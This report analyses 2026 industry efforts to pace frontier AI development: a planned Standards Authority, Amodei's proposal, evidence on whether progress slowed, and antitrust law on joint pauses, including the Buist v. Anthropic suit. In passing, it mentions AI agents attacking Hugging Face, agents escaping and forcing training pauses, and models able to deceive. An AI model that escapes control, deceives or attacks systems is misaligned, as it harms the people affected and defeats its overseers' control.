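Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to create a body with a more active role than the Forum. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

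Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

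Anthropic's conditional promises are hard to apply because evidence is lacking, and common tests would help with that. If certified auditors gave every developer the same tests, each company could see how careful the others were. But verification would change the two-company game only if it caught a cheating company early enough for its rival to respond. Tests just before release might come too late, so the authority would also need information about training.

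Sharing threat information and agreeing on tests are easier than slowing down because a company gives up little by taking part. But a company can gain a lot by breaking an agreement to delay a stronger model, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain. So far, the penalty for breaking a joint promise has been criticism, perhaps with some lost recruits or customers. That may be enough to get a company to publish a safety report, but there is no example of it making a frontier developer postpone a training run it wanted to start.

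To do better, the planned authority would have to fill two gaps, the first of which is its limited membership. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, although they could be included later if their models became capable enough. If the authority's members slowed down together, they could delay the American frontier only until the best developer outside it caught up.

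The other gap is enforcement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modeling the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but have not said what powers it would have. FINRA can fine or expel its members. It also has a federal regulator above it, as does the nuclear industry's own inspection body. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm generally has to stop doing that business. An AI company that left a purely voluntary authority could keep training models.

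## What happened when American companies tried to slow down together in 2026?

None of the industry's joint promises since Seoul has limited how fast a company can build stronger models. Between June and November 2026, the heads of several leading American developers said publicly that they wanted such a limit, and three of the companies held talks about safety. By December 5, they had not announced a common limit.

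### The June essay and the July statement

On June 4 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on how much of the work of building AI the company had already handed to AI. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and the company was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic didn't think recursive self-improvement had arrived, but warned that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026).

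Anthropic wrote in an essay that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," according to a passage quoted in Scientific American. It didn't offer to pause alone. In a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, Anthropic conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less. The pause arithmetic leads to the same conclusion when the leading company has only a small lead over its American rivals.

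Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. EM360Tech adds that the labs would need clear rules on when a pause begins, when it ends and who checks compliance.

A pause of this kind would leave the national lead intact. If the best American and Chinese developers all stop for three months, a six-month lead is still six months at the end. But the pause can't start until companies in at least two countries agree to it and someone can inspect them. No other large American developer responded immediately, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier said he was open to a pause that applied to everyone.

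Employees at the leading companies took the next step on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, by publishing the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. A copy of the list saved that day by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

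The statement asked for less than its title suggests. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but it didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

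Signing required little of people, since they spoke for themselves and asked the government to act. Still, trust decides the outcome of a stag hunt, and each company now knew that senior people at its rivals saw the danger in much the same way. It could not infer from this what those rivals would do. Meta's chief scientist signed, for example, but Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly later opposed a plan for federal oversight.

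### Amodei's proposal

By September some of the same people wanted to slow down immediately. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives." That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. He said it might do so jointly with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree. On September 11 a Fortune editor asked him why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk and make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

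The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm would do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

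1. **Evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do regardless of its rivals.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

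Because the frontier models are American, the second step is in practice mostly an American slowdown. For the third step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival countries test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

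Under the plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

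Amodei also claimed that companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." The part about commercial advantage is fairly easy to defend, because if every American developer slows by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. The companies might all grow more slowly, and one that stayed out of the deal could catch up, but no member would lose customers to another.

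The part about the national lead is harder. If American and Chinese developers improve at the same speed and neither copies the other, a one-year American delay turns a six-month lead into a six-month deficit.

If American research runs 1.9 times as fast as China's, as Parrack estimates, American developers could slow to the Chinese pace without reducing the national lead. Work that would have taken them 13 months would take 25, giving them an extra year. But there has been little sign of such an advantage since 2023. Amodei would also slow China by keeping export controls on advanced chips. A lead of several months isn't long enough to provide the time he wants, so his claim depends on the chip advantage, on Chinese developers copying most of what they know, or on China agreeing to slow down too.

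### How rivals and the White House responded

Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, wrote "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

On September 15, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The same day, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relayed a report that private discussions had covered a new safety body, an idea that became the planned Standards Authority. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test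 Each Other’s AI* describes a narrower arrangement between those two companies. Cross-testing and common standards would help each company judge how careful the others were, but neither would require any company to delay training its next model.

The companies also disagreed about whether they needed permission to coordinate. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would matter for pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Both sides may have been right, because sharing safety tests is different from agreeing to hold back a product.

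The government offered no support. President Trump had already rejected pacing as a gift to China. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). The accord he signed with six companies two weeks later set no limit on pace.

### The objections

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were free to slow down without a new regulatory framework. This is true of any one company, and Altman partly conceded it when he spoke about not waiting for legislation. ABC News also notes that the leading developers could in theory slow their models at any time. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each player is free to cooperate and does worse by cooperating alone. Sacks's point is stronger against companies that say they want to slow down but don't take even the steps that would do little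 harm to their competitive position.

**Companies shouldn't write their own rules.** The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. OpenAI had said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He considers Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, a closer precedent.

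Amodei did ask governments to make other companies admit evaluators, so he and Karpf both want some compulsion but disagree about who should design the rules. The worry about self-interest is stronger for the second step, because an agreement that slows everyone equally also preserves everyone's rank. In September Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, so neither stood to gain much over the other. Smaller developers and those that release open models had more to lose. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

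Trump's objection that China would gain is a strong one if the second step is taken alone, for the reasons given above. Amodei replied that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, but he was discussing a limit that both sides would accept. Astral Codex Ten calculates that safety rules would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent. That is a good answer to people who think audits will lose the race, but it doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz replies more directly that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

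Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the plan was too timid, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He writes that the American lead is "nowhere near that long" (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. That fallback would spend almost the whole national lead, and someone would have to hold every American company to that same speed.

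Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when Häggström thinks he needs to stop. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Five months earlier, the Anthropic Institute had wanted the world to have the option of a pause. It is possible to want that option without wanting to use it, but the emphasis had clearly changed.

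### Did anything slow down?

The Epoch index allows a rough test. Epoch AI estimated that the best public score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record in early September 2026 with 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on November 9.

| Period | Rise in the best public score | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since September 2024 | | 14 points |
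| End of 2025 to September 3, 2026 | 12 to 15 points | 18 to 22 points |
| September 3 to November 9 | 5 points | 27 points |
| September 3 to December 5, if 174 was still the record | 5 points | 20 points |

The second row is a range because Epoch AI's newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra three points more than Lee had. The record also moves in jumps, so the rate depends on the start and end dates. The last row is therefore fairer to the companies than the third, which ends on the day of a jump. Even so, the frontier rose faster than the long-run trend after the September essay, and about as fast as it had earlier in the year. Epoch AI also found that Fable 5.2 beat the trend. The difference from the trend over three months is a point and a half, which is too little to show that progress sped up, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

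Releases followed a similar pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least six new models in the 11 weeks from September 3. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol when the Hugging Face story broke in July. GPT-6 Astra followed about two months later, and GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half months after that. The second gap would have been shorter if OpenAI hadn't scrapped GPT-6.1. The number of releases is a crude measure because the government also affects it. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks in the summer.

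The companies slowed some work, but never by agreement with each other. OpenAI paused training twice because agents had escaped, and Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining and to wait 14 days.

Altman set a stricter standard on September 11, when he said OpenAI couldn't "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on monitoring and alignment. Less than ten weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied for the highest public score. The company had tightened its security in between and could argue that five points isn't "much further." Without an agreed limit, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it met that standard.

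### What public data cannot show

Public scores lag behind the work that produces them. Both of November's leading models were probably well into development when Amodei published his essay, so a slowdown that began in September might not show up in scores until 2027. Anthropic's pretraining delay couldn't have affected a model it released in November.

The definition of pacing causes a deeper problem, because outsiders don't know how fast a company could go if it tried. Amodei warned that "progress will still seem fast." If AI is speeding up AI research as much as he thinks, a developer could hold back a good deal and still beat the old trend. Conversely, a company that kept its best model for internal use would look slow in public while its research accelerated.

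To tell whether the companies slowed down, outsiders would need to know when each one started its large training runs, how it divided its chips between capability and safety research, and how soon it began using new models to develop their successors. Companies publish little of this. The limited evidence available, such as METR's October assessment of Anthropic and the rise in experiments at OpenAI, suggests faster work. But these two examples measure different things, and neither covers Google DeepMind.

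A common limit would require the same measurements from every company that joined, and would leave the leader with little lead to use if the talks failed. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is on course to have less than a month of lead when it reaches the strongest AI it thinks it can control, which is when it would most want to stop.

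## Is an agreement to slow down legal under antitrust law?

If AI companies agreed to limit the pace of development, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their best products, which American antitrust law treats more harshly than almost any other kind of agreement. Amodei thought the companies would need a waiver for some of their discussions, while Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for one. No court has ruled on an agreement to pause AI development for safety, so both were guessing how a judge would rule.

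### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade," so a company that acts alone can't violate it. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

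Some agreements meet the second part automatically. Under the rule of *per se illegality*, courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output without hearing any justification, even if the companies meant well.

Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff first has to show harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a great deal.

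Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists who can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement, and only the Justice Department can prosecute criminal violations. State attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and rival companies, who collect three times their losses if they win.

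### Is a pause an output restriction?

If three companies agree not to train stronger models for three months, their customers will get the next models later than they would have if the companies had kept competing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that this is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal per se, because they are so likely to harm competition.

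A pause on training would restrict research rather than current AI sales, but antitrust enforcers have challenged agreements to restrict research before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled, so no court decided whether the agreement was illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protects the public, AI companies would be holding back technology that might endanger it. That difference would help them only if the court agreed to consider their purpose.

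AI companies that agreed to slow down would have some chance of avoiding the per se rule, under which courts condemn an agreement without examining its actual effects on competition. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some limits. Courts also hesitate to apply it to unfamiliar kinds of agreement, and no court has considered a training pause triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities. A pause tied to such tests would have a better chance than a bare agreement to launch no new models before spring.

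### Why safety is a difficult defense

An agreement to slow down might be illegal even if a court judged it under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a court may ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition.

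The best argument for a joint pause is very close to the one the engineers lost with. AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma would tell the court that competition forces them to be careless. A smaller chance of catastrophe benefits the public, but it doesn't obviously benefit competition.

An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that the engineers' case lets agencies or courts weigh safety against competition. The expert opposes giving them that power because companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too.

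The companies could argue that safety is good for competition. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so common tests would help them compare models, and companies would then compete on safety as well as price. This argument is a good defense of common tests but gives little support to a pause. The companies could also argue that a large enough accident would destroy the market, but that argument is weaker.

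Lower courts have occasionally been more flexible. The Ivy League universities and MIT once agreed not to outbid one another with scholarships for needy students. In 1993 a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider the agreement's social benefits, such as wider access to college. The case later settled. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously refused to give college sports special treatment for their social value, and said such requests should go to Congress.

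Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer.

Plaintiffs would also argue that each company could have paused alone, which would restrain trade less than a joint pause. The companies have a good answer, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, so a pause by only one of them would barely slow progress at the frontier.

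A pause works well only if it covers every leading American developer, but an agreement that covers all of them leaves customers with the fewest alternatives, so it looks worst under the rule of reason. The companies could reply that customers can turn to Chinese models. That would help them in court, but they would be conceding that Chinese developers are close enough to take their customers during a pause.

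### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed scheme in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. A *coordinated pause* is an agreement among developers to stop specified work under the same conditions. In their scheme:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, stops work on similar models, and publishes no related research.
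3. The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the companies stop. Felstead's 2025 paper assesses the legal risk of each.

When one company pauses voluntarily, only public pressure makes the others stop. The legal risk is low because the companies have made no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that competitors don't break section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by behaving alike. Each company may watch the others slow down and decide for its own reasons to do the same.

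Companies still have to be careful about what they say in public. The FTC can use a separate law against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival ignores the invitation. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to tell its only rival how they could end a price war, and Valassis settled. In a June 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The essay was about safety and called for a public system of verification, which makes it very different from the Valassis case, but it was also a conditional offer to competitors.

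In a pausing agreement, the companies sign a contract to have their models tested, to warn one another of failures and to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as a plain output restriction, which is illegal per se.

Each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause whenever the auditor reports that its own model or a rival's has failed a test. This arrangement carries an intermediate antitrust risk. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still take another company's product off the market.

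Signing separate contracts with a shared auditor wouldn't give the companies much protection from antitrust law. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a movie theater chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, because each went along knowing that the others had received the same invitation. METR, which already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would be an obvious shared auditor, but the companies would need legal advice before letting its findings at one company stop work at the other.

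If the law orders every developer to pause, a company that obeys isn't conspiring with anyone. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961. A later section discusses whether such a law would work.

Felstead also applies this analysis to OpenAI's old promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Stopping work would be OpenAI's own decision and therefore lawful. But the Charter also promised to "start assisting" the rival, on terms to be settled case by case. The rival would presumably have to consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one stops competing.

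### A credible pause is also good evidence

Felstead argues in his June 2026 article that a pause works better if it includes "commitment, notification obligations, verification, and consequences for defection." But in court, each of these would help prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

Penalties and verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but antitrust law makes it risky for companies to arrange either among themselves. Courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so if one company secretly kept training, the others probably couldn't sue it for breach of contract. They would have to punish it themselves, for example by cutting it off from shared research, which could also get them sued.

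Companies in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, don't need a binding agreement. They can publish their own policies, let outside evaluators report on whether they follow them, and respond to what they see. Antitrust law leaves a fair amount of room for this. It restricts companies most in a prisoner's dilemma, where only a binding agreement would hold.

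### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers will get less for their money.

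Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case built on press reports and the executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or inside witnesses, in which the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. In this account, Amodei's essay was the offer, Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day by endorsing it, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the agreement three days later when he spoke about the companies' joint safety work.

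The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows they meant to go ahead anyway. They want triple damages, a court order against the slowdown and a jury trial.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to July, when employees of several companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut," in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private deals among these companies govern its safety.

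The case looks weak in at least three places:

- **The agreement.** Nobody named a date, a speed or a model. Musk's "Dario is right" endorses an idea but doesn't promise to do anything. Lehane was talking about safety work, which need not involve delaying a product. *Interstate Circuit* allows a court to infer an agreement from an invitation and what followed, but there the distributors had actually done what the theater chain asked.
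- **The harm.** To win damages, subscribers have to show that they lost something, but the companies kept releasing better and cheaper models that autumn. A court order requires only a threat of harm, so that part of the case may be easier.
- **The lobbying.** The July statement asked the US government for help, which companies and their employees have a right to do. The plaintiffs say they have no objection to companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

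The companies' best factual defense is therefore that nothing slowed down, which is awkward for executives to argue after telling the public that the industry must slow down.

No ruling seems to have been reported by early December. Judges usually take months to decide whether a case like this can go ahead, so this one is probably still at an early stage. If it does go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal records of the private talks, which might contain stronger evidence than the executives' public statements. Even a weak lawsuit gives the companies a reason to put less in writing and to avoid discussing pace at all.

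### How much is prohibition, and how much is fear?

Most safety work doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Felstead writes that it isn't clear that legitimate collaboration on safety would break the law, and that courts would probably uphold most of it under the rule of reason. The table follows his analysis and extends it to a few cases discussed above.

| What companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
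|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Test each other's released models; share jailbreaks, accident reports and safety methods | Low | Each company stays free to compete |
| Do safety research together; develop common tests | Low | A 1984 law on joint research, since expanded, helps to protect this work |
| Share launch dates, prices or details of unreleased models | Moderate or higher | Rivals could use the information to compete less |
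| Let a shared auditor's warning stop everyone | Moderate to high | One company's result restricts another's output |
| Agree to a joint pause or speed limit | High | It resembles an output restriction |
| Agree on prices or divide up customers to pay for safety | Almost certainly illegal | Good motives are no defense |

Companies already do much of the low-risk work, for example through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust enforcers. They may also have wanted to keep secrets from each other, and changing the law would not remove that motive.

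Fear of a lawsuit can deter a company even when it expects to win. Felstead describes a company's top lawyer contemplating years of litigation, triple damages, copycat class actions and state attorneys general whom a friendly federal government can't call off. If 100 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5 percent less, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the tripled damages $3.6 billion. Any one of the companies in the agreement could have to pay the whole amount, including the damages owed to its rivals' customers. An award of that size is less than a month of OpenAI's recent operating losses, so it wouldn't destroy a frontier developer, but few lawyers would recommend taking the risk.

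The companies also have a motive to exaggerate the antitrust problem, because it gives them a convenient excuse for not slowing down. Antitrust law didn't stop any of them from pausing alone, admitting evaluators or exchanging safety tests. It is a serious obstacle only to a binding agreement on pace, but the companies would need such an agreement to spend much of the national lead together without waiting for a law.

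### Who wants to change the law?

The proposals differ in how much they would protect and in who would have to act.

| Proposal | Who favors it | Would it protect a joint pause from private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow waiver for safety talks | Amodei | Only if Congress passed it, and if it covered more than talks |
| Exemption for sharing information about risks | Felstead | Probably not |
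| Broader law on joint research | Felstead | Partly, if Congress amended it to cover pauses |
| New agency guidance | Felstead; most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel | No, though a judge might find it persuasive |
| Letter from the Justice Department about a specific plan | Felstead; several of the panel | No |
| Standards body under existing law | One member of the panel | No |
| No change | Some of the panel | No |

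Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." But enforcement agencies can only promise not to sue. They can't take away the right of subscribers or states to sue, and the first lawsuit came from subscribers. Protection from all such lawsuits generally requires an act of Congress. (The next section covers one existing exception, for voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.) A waiver for conversations also wouldn't cover a resulting agreement to slow down.

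Some senators have tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026).

The Trump administration has been hostile to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

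Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, a much bigger request than Amodei's. "Moat-digging" means using safety rules to keep competitors out. The charge fits a private deal among three leading companies better than it fits a rule with open membership and public tests.

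Criticism also comes from people who want tougher regulation of big technology companies. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, but they don't oppose safety talks in principle. They propose a way to structure the talks until Washington has better leadership.

A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. Antitrust agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks the idea has considerable merit. The exemption would suit urgent warnings, such as news of a dangerous capability. But companies couldn't safely rely on it for a pause, because a company that stops training isn't clearly giving anyone "information or assistance."

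The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to companies that do research together under a contract. If the companies notify the government, they risk paying single damages instead of triple. Joint tests of dangerous capabilities would probably qualify.

A pause almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because the act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or, in most cases, what research they do outside the venture. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, as long as the process was open, temporary and subject to review. Courts would then judge a pause under the rule of reason, but companies would still have to deal with the engineers' case.

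From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, for example when the companies involved together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The leading AI companies would have been far too big to qualify. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated, over the objection of Ferguson, who was then an FTC commissioner but not yet its chair.

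In early 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work, as Felstead's June article notes. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Ferguson's dissent suggests he sees some value in guidelines, but his remarks in September suggest AI companies shouldn't expect generous ones. New guidelines could at least confirm that the low-risk work in the table above is safe from antitrust challenge, and specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

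A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. The department can say that it does, say that it doesn't, or decline to answer. Even after a favorable letter, it can change its mind and sue. No AI company had asked for a letter about safety work when Felstead wrote his paper in 2025, perhaps because a refusal to answer would have left the company worse off than before.

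Asking for a business review letter is still the easiest way to find out what the government would tolerate. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a good subject for one, since its founders already have something specific to describe.

The research act also protects organizations that develop standards, but only if they follow open and balanced procedures. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, which can face antitrust liability if they abuse the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with people who voted to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code. The Supreme Court let a plastic pipe manufacturer's antitrust case stand. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would run a similar risk if the Standards Authority wrote tests that kept out smaller developers or open models without a good safety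 reason.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown of AI needed special protection. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption. Some thought existing law could already tell honest safety work from collusion. The most common view was that the law is adequate but that guidance would help. One expert asked the agencies for "prompt (!)" answers, and also recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

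One of the experts who opposed an exemption said that the leading developers had already shown that their incentives don't make them careful, and that the government should regulate AI in advance. Felstead wants to make cooperation easier, but he also regards a law that orders developers to stop at a dangerous threshold as the cleanest solution, because companies that obey it wouldn't have to justify stopping to an antitrust court. He considers such a law the least likely solution to happen soon.

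## When has government let competitors coordinate before?

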